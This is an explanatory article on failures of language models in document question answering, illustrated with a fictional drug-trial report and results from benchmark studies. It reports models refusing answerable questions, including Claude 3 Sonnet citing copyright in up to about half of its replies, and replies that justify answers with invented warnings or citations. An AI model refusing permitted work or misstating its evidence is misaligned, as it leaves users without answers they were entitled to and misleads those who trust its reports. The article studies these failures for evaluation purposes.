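# How language models fail at answering questions about documents: ignored questions, invented justifications and over-literal reading

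## How a model answers a question about a document, and three ways it goes wrong

In document question answering, a system answers a question from a text that comes with it. A lawyer might upload a lease and ask whether the tenant can leave early, or a doctor might paste in a trial report and ask how patients coped with the drug. The reply is written by a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. *DOCBENCH* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests such systems with 1,102 questions about 229 real PDF files. The documents average 46,377 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the questions average about 16.

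Lawyers, clinicians, journalists and researchers work from more documents than they can read closely, and many now use a model for some of the reading. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 39% of US physicians reported using AI to summarize medical research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) found that 74% of legal professionals who already use generative AI use it to review documents, though Thomson Reuters sells such tools. Neither figure measures question answering separately, so they only roughly indicate how common the practice is.

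A reply can fail the reader even when the document contains the answer and every sentence sounds right. The model may summarise the document without answering the question. It may answer correctly but justify the answer with something that isn't in the document. Or it may read the wording too literally and miss what it implies.

### The prompt and the reply

The prompt is everything the model receives before it replies, usually an instruction, the document and the question. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) includes a full example. The instruction tells the model to answer entirely from the context and to cite every line the answer rests on. Next comes a long document with numbered lines, followed by the question "Which character cannot eat Brandade?" According to line 1,284, Stuart has been vegan for years. Brandade contains fish, so the right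 reply is Stuart, with line 1,284 as the evidence.

Software joins these parts into one sequence of tokens. Markers, which are also tokens, may show where the instruction stops and the user's text starts, but the question's handful of tokens are still in the same sequence as the document's thousands. The model then computes how likely each possible next token is. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example "The capital of Hungary is", which a model will probably continue with "Budapest". The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

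The model produces its verdict, its reasons and any quotations through this same procedure. It writes quotations token by token, so they match the document only if the model reproduces them correctly. The procedure doesn't check quotations against the source, but a developer can add a separate program that does.

### Whole documents and retrieved passages

The simplest method is to put the whole document into the prompt. This works as long as the text fits in the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. The company annual reports that Zou and colleagues collected averaged 192 pages and about 149,000 tokens, while the largest context window among the open models in their study was 128,000 tokens. Windows have grown since, and Banerjee and colleagues tested some newer models on texts of up to a million characters.

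In the other set-up, called retrieval, a program cuts a collection into short passages, ranks them by how closely each resembles the question, and puts only the top few into the prompt. Banerjee and colleagues cut 609 news articles into 6,296 passages of 256 tokens. They ranked the passages with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists.

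Retrieval keeps prompts short, but it does badly with questions that need several facts, because the passage containing the second fact may not look much like the question. With ten passages per question, the search found at least one of the necessary facts for 82% of questions and all of them for only 19%. Three models' accuracy was 26 to 34 percentage points lower with ten retrieved passages than with a prompt containing all the source articles in full, plus 20 irrelevant ones. That comparison favors the full articles, because the search had to pick passages from the whole collection, while the other prompt always included the right articles. When both set-ups used the same eleven research papers, all five models tested still did better with whole documents, but by only 5 to 13 points out of 100, on 38 questions.

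So the choice between whole documents and retrieval is less settled than the larger gap suggests. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026), in its review of earlier work, reports that whole documents work better when resources permit, that retrieval costs less, and that recent studies contradict one another. With either method, a model can summarise instead of answering, invent reasons or read too literally.

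### Two places an answer can come from

A model can also answer from knowledge it gained in training instead of from the document. Fouilhé and colleagues tested this in 31 models, using prompts that state a falsehood ("The capital of Poland is London") and then ask about it. Larger models tended to rely more on what they had memorised, though model families differed widely. The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the rate of memorised answers by 95 percentage points.

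Commercial assistants mostly follow the document unless the prompt tells them otherwise. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) placed a false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, such as one naming the wrong director for an obscure film. Without further instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the false answer more than 97% of the time. In a follow-up with 100 of these questions, telling them to use only the document raised that to 100%. Telling them to use their own knowledge, with the false sentence still in the prompt, reduced it to between 6% and 12%. With that same instruction, two open models gave the false answer more often, Llama 4 Maverick in 51% of cases and DeepSeek V3 in 71%. The "documents" in this experiment were single sentences, so the results may not carry over to a forty-page report.

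A reply doesn't show which source produced it. If the sentence about the film had been true, the model would have given the same name whichever source it used. Banerjee and colleagues point out that, in their own example, checking only for the answer "Stuart" doesn't show whether the model used line 1,284 or got there by luck. Similarly, someone who asks about a published trial of a well-known drug can't tell from the reply whether the model is reporting what that paper found or what many other papers said about the drug.

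### An invented trial report

The following trial and replies are fictional. A short report describes a test of a new drug in 120 patients, half on the drug and half on a placebo. Before the trial ended, 18 patients left the drug group and 4 left the placebo group. The investigators recorded side effects only in patients who finished. The report states that "side effects were mild". A reader gives a model the whole report and asks, "Does this report show that the drug is well tolerated?"

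| Kind of reply | Text of the reply |
|---|---|
| Good answer | No. Eighteen of the 60 patients on the drug left the trial, against 4 of the 60 on placebo. The investigators recorded side effects only among patients who finished, so "mild" does not cover the ones who dropped out. |
| Ignored question | The trial compared a new drug with a placebo in 120 patients. Eighteen patients left the drug group and 4 left the placebo group. Among patients who finished, side effects were mild. |
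| Invented justification | No. The authors warn that the drug's tolerability remains uncertain and advise doctors to monitor patients closely. |
| Over-literal reading | Yes. The report states that side effects were mild. |

The good answer rests on two facts. First, 30% of the drug group dropped out, against about 7% of the placebo group, and patients often stop a treatment because of its side effects. The FDA's *Adverse Reactions Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2006) asks drug makers to identify, at the start of that section of the label, any reactions that led to a significant rate of discontinuation in trials. Second, "mild" describes only 42 of the 60 people assigned to the drug, and the other 18 may well have had the worst side effects. The right answer to whether the report shows good tolerability is therefore "no", although the report doesn't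 show poor tolerability either, because it gives no reasons for the dropouts.

Specialists in trial reporting would object to the report on much the same grounds. In *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting harms in randomised trials, Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023) ask for the number of patients assigned, treated and analysed for harms in each group, along with losses and the reasons for them. They also advise against the term "side effect", which patient representatives felt plays down harm. Real reports have had similar gaps. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review of 133 trial reports from six general medical journals in 2006 and 2007, which found that 48% gave no information on patients who withdrew because of an adverse event.

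Every sentence of the summary is true, and the summary contains both facts that the good answer uses. But the reader has to put them together, and a reader in a hurry will probably remember only the last word, "mild". This is an ignored question, a reply that may be true to the document but lacks responsiveness, meaning that it does not answer what the reader asked.

The reply with the warning gets the verdict right, and a grader who looked only at the word "No" would pass it. But the report contains no such warning. Trial reports often include similar warnings, which may be enough to make a model likely to produce one whether or not this report has it. An invented justification is a reason, quotation or citation that the document does not contain or does not support. A cited passage supports a claim if it backs the claim when read alone, whether or not it actually led the model to its answer.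 The doctor who asked may never notice that the warning was invented, or may repeat it to a colleague as if it came from the report.

By contrast, the reply "Yes, side effects were mild" uses a real quotation but draws the wrong conclusion from it. The question is about tolerability, and the report has a sentence that sounds like an answer, but the reply doesn't account for who was missing when the investigators recorded side effects. This is an over-literal reading, which follows the surface wording of the document or the question and misses what it implies. A program that searched the report for the quoted words would find them and miss the error.

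These three names are working labels, and published taxonomies divide these errors differently. One reply can also fail in more than one way, for example by giving a long summary instead of answering the question and then ending with an invented warning.

### When the model never had the right text

If the reader's system had used retrieval, and the search had passed on only the sentence about mild side effects, "Yes" would be an understandable reading of the text in the prompt. The reply would be the same as the over-literal one, but the main fault would lie in the search. At most, the model could have replied that one sentence was not enough to answer the question.

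Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues (2026), in *ORBITAI*, measured how much missing text can lower a model's accuracy, using a small synthetic workplace with three short documents, 16 task records and 16 chat messages. On 80 questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored 60% when it received only retrieved documents and 86% when it could also consult the tasks and the chat. It scored 23% with no workspace material, nearly all of it from correctly declining the 16 questions that had no answer in the workspace. Missing text can also make a model decline too often. In the test with eleven research papers, Banerjee and colleagues found that models working from retrieved passages refused 24% to 40% of the questions that had an answer, compared with 13% to 18% for models given the whole papers.

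Tables, charts and scans cause a similar problem at an earlier stage, when software converts a file for the model or the model reads an image. Zou and colleagues asked several now-superseded systems for the percentage change in a company's offshore stores, which a chart showed rising from 326 to 390. Claude 3 used 288 and 348 instead, and KimiChat replied that the document did not give the figure. GPT-4 read the right numbers but miscalculated the percentage, so its error belongs to neither group.

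Putting the correct text into the prompt and asking again can show where a bad reply went wrong. Banerjee and colleagues did something close to this by ensuring that the prompt contained the source news articles. Even then, GPT-5 answered 14% of 50 questions incorrectly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 18% and Gemini 3 Flash 22%.

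## How the errors are sorted and counted

The usual score for question answering is accuracy, the share of replies whose answer matches a reference answer. Suppose a grader scores the four replies about the invented trial, with "No" as the reference. The good answer and the reply with the made-up warning pass, while the summary and the "Yes" fail, so accuracy is 50%. A developer can't tell from that number that one of the passing replies is unsafe to repeat, or that the two failures need different repairs.

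*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a right answer comes with the right evidence. It tested models on 1,124 questions about 273 long PDFs. For each question, a model had to list the pages that held the evidence, draw boxes around the relevant regions, state the facts found there and then answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, at 78.9%, but only 14% of its correct answers came with complete evidence. GPT-5.4 was less accurate, at 62.7%, but had the highest share of correct answers with complete evidence, at 29%.

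The standard was strict, though. The evidence had to include all the required pages, regions and facts, and a fact counted only if a citation in a prescribed format followed it. A true statement followed by "on page 14" did not count. Many of the incomplete cases probably reflect gaps in the evidence rather than inventions.

### Four checks on a reply

A grader can learn more by checking responsiveness and support separately from correctness. A fourth check, for causal faithfulness, is whether the cited passage or stated reasoning led the model to its answer.

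With the trial report in hand, a grader can judge responsiveness, correctness and support from the text.

| Reply | Responsiveness | Correctness | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Ignored question | Fail | No answer to grade | Pass |
| Invented justification | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Over-literal reading | Pass | Fail | Pass, on the quoted sentence alone |

The over-literal reply passes on support because "side effects were mild", read alone, backs the claim that patients tolerated the drug well. A grader who reads the whole report, including the part about dropouts, would probably fail the reply on support too.

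There is no column for causal faithfulness, which is whether the reason a model gives actually led to its answer, because this can't be determined from the text alone. A model might tend to answer "No" whenever someone asks whether a small trial shows that a drug is safe, and cite the dropouts only afterwards as a reason. Checking for this requires an experiment, such as removing or altering the passage about the dropouts and asking again.

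For replies with citations, two ratios turn support into a number:

citation recall = claims that their cited passages support ÷ all claims in the reply

citation precision = citations that support their own claim ÷ all citations in the reply

Suppose a model writes four sentences about the trial. It reports in the first that 18 patients left the drug group and in the second that 4 left the placebo group, citing the sentence on dropouts both times. In the third, it adds that the investigators recorded side effects only in patients who finished, but cites the sentence about mild side effects, which doesn't support this. In the fourth, it claims that the report advises doctors to monitor patients closely, and cites nothing. Two of the four claims are supported by their citations, so recall is 50%. Two of the three citations support their claims, so precision is 67%. If the model had given a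 citation only for its first sentence, precision would be 100% but recall would be 25%, so it makes little sense to report only one of the two measures.

Neither ratio depends on the question. If the model had summarised the trial and cited the right sentence for every statement, it would have scored 100% on both without answering the question. The over-literal reply could also score well.

Checking every claim by hand is slow, but citation precision and recall can also be measured automatically with an entailment model, which takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) traces this automatic method to ALCE, a 2023 benchmark by Gao and colleagues.

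Feng and colleagues define precision and recall a little differently. Page precision is the share of the model's listed pages that human annotators had also marked as evidence, and page recall is the share of the annotators' pages that the model listed. Qwen3.6 Plus scored 73% on precision and 85% on recall, so it found most of the annotators' pages, but about a quarter of the pages it listed were not among them. If the model lists a page that supports the answer but that the annotators missed, its precision score falls.

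### Letting the failures suggest the categories

The four checks start from a decision about what can go wrong. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) instead builds its categories from a large number of failed replies. ErrorMap is the procedure, and ErrorAtlas is the resulting list of categories.

The procedure begins with replies that a benchmark has marked wrong. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, receives the question, the failed reply, the reference answer if one exists, and up to three correct replies from other models. It lists what a correct solution needs, goes through the failed reply item by item with quotations, and identifies the first major error. It writes a short summary of that error and a label of a few words, such as "Incomplete solution set". The researchers chose the first major error because an early mistake tends to make later steps wrong.

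Next, the model groups the labels. It reads up to 500 at a time, along with how often each one occurs, and proposes no more than 25 categories, each with a name and a short description. It revises the list with each new batch, then checks the final list for overlaps. Finally, it assigns each label to a single category, 50 labels at a time. Running the grouping again within a category splits it into subcategories.

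Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied this to 83 models and 35 datasets. They sampled about a tenth of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in all, and grouped the errors into 17 categories. By the published percentages, missing required elements ranked first, with 15.6% of the errors, and appeared in 82 of the 83 models. Misread specifications ranked second with 11.5%, and irrelevant or extraneous content seventh with 7.1%. But a separate list in the paper, also labelled as running from most to least common, puts logical reasoning errors first, missing elements second and misread specifications fifth.

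One of the failures resembles ignoring the question. Someone asked what Tasmar, a drug for Parkinson's disease, contains, and the reference answer listed its active and inactive ingredients. GPT-4o named the active ingredient, then explained what the drug treats, how it works and why doctors watch for liver damage. It left out all the inactive ingredients, so a reader couldn't have learned from the answer whether the tablets contain lactose. ErrorMap labeled this error "Omission of Required Ingredient List".

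Another failure is closer to over-literal reading. The passage was a 1931 speech in which Stalin lists the foreign powers that had beaten Russia because of its backwardness, and the question was which later foreign-policy decision those defeats best support. DeepSeek V3 chose the launch of Sputnik, on the grounds that it showed Russia was no longer backward. The reference answer was the creation of the Warsaw Pact, a military alliance. The model focused on the word "backward" and missed that the speech is about defence.

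These rankings don't measure how often each error occurs in document question answering, because the datasets also include competition mathematics, programming, calls to software tools, medical questions and descriptions of tables. "Missing required element", for example, also covers a mathematics reply in which Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite found all three solutions to an equation but put only one in its final answer. The frequency of each error depends heavily on the mix of tasks. On three benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, irrelevant content accounted for only 10 of 2,744 errors.

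ErrorMap can also miss invented justifications, because it examines only replies with wrong answers or scores below a threshold. If a benchmark grades only the verdict, a reply with the right verdict and a made-up reason isn't counted.

### Categories made for documents

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 types of error in systems that search a collection of documents before they answer, grouped by the step that causes them. Three arise when the software cuts documents into passages, three in the search, and two when a second model reorders the search results and drops the low-ranked ones. The other eight arise when the model writes the reply.

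Their "contextual misalignment" is almost the same as an ignored question. Asked to summarise the facts of M. Harris's crimes from a court judgment, the system replied that Harris was guilty of homicide and had received a life sentence. Both statements were true, but the reply left out that she had tampered with her business partner's brakes. "Fabricated content" covers a reply that said a patient had a history of Parkinson's disease, when the hospital record described him as generally healthy before his symptoms began. "Misinterpretation" is broader than over-literal reading. In their example, the user asked what sentences two defendants had received, and the model gave one defendant's sentence and the other's right to appeal.

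An automatic classifier classified 832 of the system's replies to 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine as wrong. It attributed 229 of these errors, the largest group, to the search missing relevant passages, and 178 to misinterpretation. It labelled another 34 as fabricated content, 17 as incomplete answers and 14 as contextual misalignment. Incomplete and misaligned answers together made up less than 4% of the errors, whereas missing elements were the most common error in ErrorAtlas.

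The studies differ in their rules for assigning blame as well as in their tasks. Leung and colleagues count an error against the writing step only if the model had received enough of the relevant text. If the passages were incomplete, they count an incomplete reply as an error in searching or in dividing the documents. When they changed how the system divided documents and passed more passages to the model, the number of wrong replies fell from 832 to 534. Almost all of the improvement came from these earlier steps. The number of writing errors stayed about the same, so their share rose from 33% to 54%. Better search therefore seems to increase the proportion of errors that are of the kind this report covers.

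Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked scientists to judge answers about papers they had written. Three experts and the research team worked through 68 questions and answers and identified 20 error patterns in seven categories. Ten more scientists then tried out the scheme. In one case, someone asked how a team had tested a microphone array before putting it into service. The reply was mostly accurate but left out the main test, the source of most of the lessons learned. A model developer on the project marked it as lacking detail, and the expert also noticed that it gave the tests in the wrong order.

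Without the list of patterns, the scientists mostly noticed answers that were wrong or incomplete. With it, they seemed to find subtle inventions and citation errors they had overlooked. The group had only ten people, but they were checking claims about their own papers. If they can miss an invented citation, a doctor or lawyer reading someone else's document is unlikely to do better.

In *DocScope*, Feng and colleagues analysed nearly 200 errors from four models by hand, recording the stage at which each reply went wrong and the type of mistake. When the model had the wrong pages, the most common mistake was failing to locate the evidence (56.1%). When it had the right region but stated the wrong fact, it had usually misread a table, chart or piece of scanned text (76.5%). When the evidence was largely usable but the final answer was still wrong, the most common cause was misinterpreting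 the question (30.3%), just ahead of faulty reasoning or calculation (27.3%). The 30.3% is a share of the errors at this final stage, not of all errors, and is probably based on a few dozen replies, since the study spread fewer than 200 cases over four stages.

The three failures match the categories in these schemes only roughly.

| Scheme | Ignored question | Invented justification | Over-literal reading | Does not fit |
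|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | Missing required element; irrelevant content | Factual error, in part | Misread specification, in part | Calculation, formatting and tool errors |
| Leung and colleagues | Contextual misalignment; incomplete answer, in part | Fabricated content | Misinterpretation, in part | Errors in dividing, searching and reordering text |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Incomplete answer, in part | Fabricated citations; invented technical terms | Misrepresented methods, loosely | Wrong order of events; failures to combine papers |
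| Feng and colleagues | Question misinterpretation, in part | Hallucinated evidence | Question misinterpretation, in part | Misread charts and tables; evidence not found |

Over-literal reading is the hardest of the three failures to classify. The label "question misinterpretation" can cover both taking the question too literally and answering a different question, while "misinterpretation" may cover both taking the document too literally and mixing up two defendants. Invented justifications fit the existing categories more clearly, but Leung and colleagues, like ErrorMap, classify only replies with wrong answers. Their 34 cases of fabricated content exclude correct answers with made-up reasons, so the true number of inventions could be much higher.

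### How far to trust the labels

People agree much more about answers than about evidence. Feng and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Alpha was 0.89 for whether an answer was right, 0.61 for whether a reply stated a given fact from the evidence, and 0.53 for whether the model's boxes covered the right region. A model judge (a language model that grades another model's replies) can hardly be more reliable than the human labels it has to match.

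On these narrow tasks, the best model judges agreed with the human majority on 97% of answers, about 95% of facts and 90% of regions. GPT-5.4, however, agreed on only 77% of regions, and its ratings followed the human ones less closely than a simple formula based on how much the boxes overlap did.

Identifying why a reply is wrong is much harder than recognizing that it is wrong. Human annotators checked 406 replies that the classifier built by Leung and colleagues had flagged as wrong, and confirmed that 92.9% were. They agreed with the classifier on the faulty step in 57.8% of cases and on the type of error in only 40.3%. Because the annotators checked only flagged replies, the 92.9% doesn't show how many wrong answers the classifier missed. The classifier gave the same label all ten times for 388 of the 832 errors, but this is weak evidence that the labels are correct, since a model can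 repeat the same mistake consistently.

In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) gave models the more open task of explaining what was wrong with a reply. They collected 297 failed replies from 12 datasets, including questions about long documents and questions answered from retrieved passages, and wrote down by hand what was wrong with each. GPT-4o's explanation matched the handwritten one 66% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash's 65% and Qwen2.5-32B's 69%. Another model judged whether the explanations matched, and models of that kind agreed with a human on 85% to 90% of a small sample. The annotators skipped replies with more than one problem, which made the task easier than real error analysis. All the models tested are now old, so current ones may well do better.

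The figures for ErrorMap look much higher. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues showed a second model the analyses of individual errors, it accepted 91% of them. But the second model only had to approve an explanation it was given, which is easier than finding one. In a more demanding test, the researchers reworded the instructions, ran the analysis again and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. In 25 pairs, the two runs had named different errors. Given that much disagreement, the four-point gap between missing elements and misread specifications is weak evidence of which is more common. It is safer to conclude that both are frequent.

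Automatic scores for support are weak in a different way, because a scorer that works on one dataset may fail on another. Ding and colleagues tested eight scorers against human judgements of 1,610 pairs of claims and cited evidence from four datasets. They measured each scorer by AUROC, the probability that it gives a supported claim a higher score than an unsupported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One entailment model scored 0.90 on short factual claims, the best result of the eight, but only 0.53 on long explanatory answers. BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their learned numerical representations, rose from 0.69 on the short claims to 0.91 on the long answers.

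Long answers don't fully explain the collapse, because the same entailment model was the best of the eight on another set of long answers. MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against sources, was steadier, at 0.88 and 0.85, but it wasn't the best everywhere. None of the eight stayed close to the best on all four datasets. Choosing the scorer with the best average on the other datasets worked poorly, giving an AUROC on the new dataset that was on average 0.17 below the best scorer's. Ding and colleagues also prompted a general language model to judge support. This avoided the worst drops, but it cost about 100 times as much and could give different verdicts on the same case.

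If one product has a citation precision of 80% and another has 75%, but they were measured with different scorers, the gap may not reflect any difference between the products. A developer should have people label a sample of the relevant documents, choose the scorer that agrees best with their labels, and keep using it.

### Asking more than once

Most of the figures so far come from a single reply to each question. Because the software usually picks each token partly at random, the same prompt can produce a good answer in one run and an invented warning in the next. One run per question can't show whether a model fails on the same questions every time or occasionally on any of them. Suppose a model scores 90% on 100 questions, with one run each. If it always fails the same ten, it would get 90% of the questions right in all of four runs. If it instead has a one-in-ten chance of failing on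 every question, and the runs are independent, it would get only about 66% right all four times (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66).

For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues wrote 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four closely related prompts, and tested 18 models on them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated runs and across the related prompts, their average fell to 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

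The size of the drop may not apply to leases and trial reports, because the questions weren't about long documents, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and the researchers chose prompts on which a failure by a leading model would be surprising. Repeating the test is still worthwhile for documents, because a law firm that asks the same question about 300 leases, or lets 20 employees phrase it in their own way, needs to know how often the model goes wrong across all those runs. The firm can ask each question several times, in more than one wording, apply the checks to every reply, and count how many runs ignore the question, how many invent a reason and how many pass every check.

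## Replying with a summary instead of an answer

*Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (Leng, Havens et al., 2024) tested 20 models on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means answering questions from retrieved text. One question was who scored the most goals at the 2014 World Cup. The answer was James Rodríguez, but DBRX, an open model from the software company Databricks, replied that the passage appeared to be a table of top World Cup goalscorers. It named Miroslav Klose, Ronaldo and Gerd Müller as examples, and added that the table covered both the group and knockout stages.

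That reply gives a general summary of the text without answering the question. Replies can also fail to answer the question in other ways.

### Other ways of missing the question

Some replies list details related to the topic. Databricks' *LLMのロングコンテキストRAGパフォーマンス*, the Japanese version of a 2024 blog post about the same research, includes a question about who won the last fight in the film *Real Steel*, to which the answer was Zeus. The model Mixtral returned a numbered list that began with the film's title, followed by "Boxing", "Science fiction", the studio, the director and the cast.

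A model may also answer a similar question instead of the one asked. When Leng and colleagues asked which character Michael Showers played in *The Vampire Diaries*, GPT-4 named the role of a different actor, Michael Trevino. They counted this as a wrong answer, which is reasonable because the reply doesn't show whether the model misread the name or looked up the wrong fact.

Partial answers are harder to identify because someone has to decide what a full answer contains. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked what Databricks' Data Explorer is for, it described browsing data and managing permissions but left out building queries and dashboards. The model judge marked the reply wrong. Gemini was also asked, "Can I use auto optimize on a streaming delta?" It said yes, explained the benefit and mentioned a drawback. The judge marked this reply wrong too, because it didn't name the feature's two components,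 which the user hadn't asked about. The second reply seems fine, and it failed only because the reference answer contained more than the question required.

Questions with several parts probably make partial answers more common. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes an earlier test in which models received up to ten instructions at once, and the share of replies that followed all of them fell steadily as the number of instructions rose. In another test, the best of 20 models followed only 68% of 500 instructions. These tests used general instructions rather than parts of a question about a document.

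Finally, a model can answer a question in the document instead of the user's. Suppose a lease comes with a page of common questions, including how to get the deposit back. A tenant asks whether they can leave early, and the model answers the question about the deposit. Leng and colleagues' list of failures has no separate category for this, so their counts don't show how often it happens.

### How often models do this

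The closest figures to a direct rate of summarising instead of answering come from Databricks, which used 534 real Google searches that Wikipedia pages can answer and had GPT-4o sort the failed replies into categories. One category was failing to follow the instruction, with summarising instead of answering as the example. DBRX's rate in this category was 5.2% with 8,000 tokens of context, 17.6% with 16,000 and 50.4% with 32,000, apparently as a share of all its replies.

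By 8,000 tokens, the search had already found the relevant pages for every question, so it did not cause the missing answers. Longer prompts mostly added text that the model didn't need. The category includes more than summaries, so its rate overstates how often the model summarized. However, when the researchers examined DBRX replies that GPT-4o had labelled as random or repeated text, they found that these were often attempts at a summary too. For example, when asked who the chief justice of the United States was, DBRX described the Supreme Court's history, membership and procedures.

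When GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B failed on the same questions, they mostly gave wrong answers. Claude 3 Sonnet refused to answer, citing copyright, in 3.7% of cases at 16,000 tokens and 49.5% at 64,000. When asked who had played Mrs Warboys in a British sitcom, it declined to reproduce copyrighted material and offered to summarise the relevant information instead.

All of these models are now obsolete, and DBRX could take in at most 32,000 tokens. No comparable rate seems to exist for the models people use in late 2026. Broader error counts don't provide one, because their categories mix summaries with other incomplete or irrelevant replies. The category names can also mislead. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) sorted 2,588 failures by four small models that had been given a passage containing the answer, and labelled between 61% and 100% of each model's failures "irrelevant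 generation". This label meant that the reply had no meaningful overlap with the passage, not that it ignored the question, and a summary would overlap with the passage a great deal.

### The effect of length alone

One proposed cause is that the question has too little influence on the reply when the input is long. A 25-token question beside a 25,000-token document makes up about 0.1% of the text, but its influence can be much larger than that. Models use attention, a calculation in which each token draws on other tokens in different proportions, so a well-trained model can draw heavily on a short question.

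Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of input length while keeping the question and the evidence the same, in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems that models usually solve, split each into evidence and a question, and inserted filler between the two. The tasks were school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, programming, and adding three numbers from a list of 50. In a separate run, they had the models recite the evidence and the question word for word, to check that the models could still find both.

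When essays used as filler lengthened the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly. Its accuracy in answering the same problems was still 24.2% lower than on the short versions, so it could find the evidence but was worse at using it.

The essays might have distracted the models, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell. In one example with 25,000 spaces, a model correctly calculated that *x2* was 100, but three steps later wrote that it couldn't solve the problem without knowing *x2*. Accuracy also fell when they moved the evidence to the end of the prompt, directly before the question. With 30,000 spaces before the evidence, Llama's accuracy was up to 20% lower and Mistral 7B's up to 17% lower.

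Next, they masked the filler so that the models could not attend to it. The models could use only the evidence and the question, as in the short prompt, but with a gap of up to 30,000 positions between them. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers fell from 97% to 47%, and its score in school mathematics fell from 86% to 67%.

This is good evidence that the 0.1% explanation doesn't fully account for the loss of accuracy, because the question made up as large a share of the usable text in the masked test as in the short prompt. Du and colleagues suspect that training gives models a positional bias, so they do worse when the relevant tokens are unusually far apart or far into the input. They also had Mistral recite the evidence and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of filler in the original prompt, this raised its school mathematics score from 36% to 67%.

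Larger models lost much less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o dropped 1 point on multiple-choice questions and 7 in school mathematics, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points in mathematics. A Claude model lost 68 points on multiple-choice questions, but the results table lists identical Claude figures for two unrelated tasks. This looks like a copying error, so the Claude numbers are not safe to rely on.

These experiments show that length can make a model worse at using text it has found. They measured only whether answers were correct, and most of the wrong answers may well have been attempts to answer the question, so the results don't show that length makes a model describe the document instead.

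### Newer tests with long inputs

Later models still do worse with longer inputs on many tests. *General Decision Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 with Jev, a model that can only output a decision, not a summary. Jev's accuracy on one benchmark was 93.5% for inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% for inputs of around 20,000. The other two also lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens. The long and short inputs came with different questions, so the questions for the long inputs may have been harder. Still, Jev's decline suggests that long inputs cause errors unrelated to summarising.

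*CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn from the text they receive, found that every model did worse as inputs grew, however much reasoning the researchers allowed. GPT-5.1 did best on contexts of more than 32,000 tokens, but solved only 16.2% of those tasks. Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and also found that they became less reliable with longer inputs.

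*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models follow instructions about a document, since it had them edit files over many rounds. For GPT 5.4, each extra 1,000 tokens in the document lowered the score for preserving content by about 0.7% after two rounds and 3.6% after 20. Because the loss grows with repeated editing, it probably overstates the risk in answering a single question.

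Other results are more encouraging. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models questions about full-length novels averaging more than 250,000 tokens in English. When the novel fitted in the context window, models scored 4.4 points higher on average with the whole book than with repeated searches of it. In *You don't need long context* (2026), models with software tools for opening selected parts of a file matched or beat models given the full input on almost all the long-input benchmarks. The second result probably reflects better tools and newer models, and it means a long document doesn't have to produce a long prompt.

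None of these tests counted how often a model gave a summary instead of an answer. To measure this for a current model, researchers will have to ask it the same questions with short and long versions of a document, and have people mark whether each reply addresses the question.

### Reading the document before the question

Most language models process each token using only the tokens before it. If the document comes before the question, the model processes the document without access to the question. The model can still use both when it replies, but its representation of the document may be general-purpose, which might suit a summary better than a specific answer.

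Experiments support part of this idea. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about a passage. When the answer options came after the passage, the model could use the passage while processing them, and blocking this lowered accuracy by 26.8% on average. When the options came first, the model had to process them without the passage. Replacing its internal values for those options with values from the more accurate passage-first order raised accuracy by 6.0%. So the text available to a token when the model processes it affects the answer. But the experiment tested options processed without the passage, which is the reverse of a document processed without the question.

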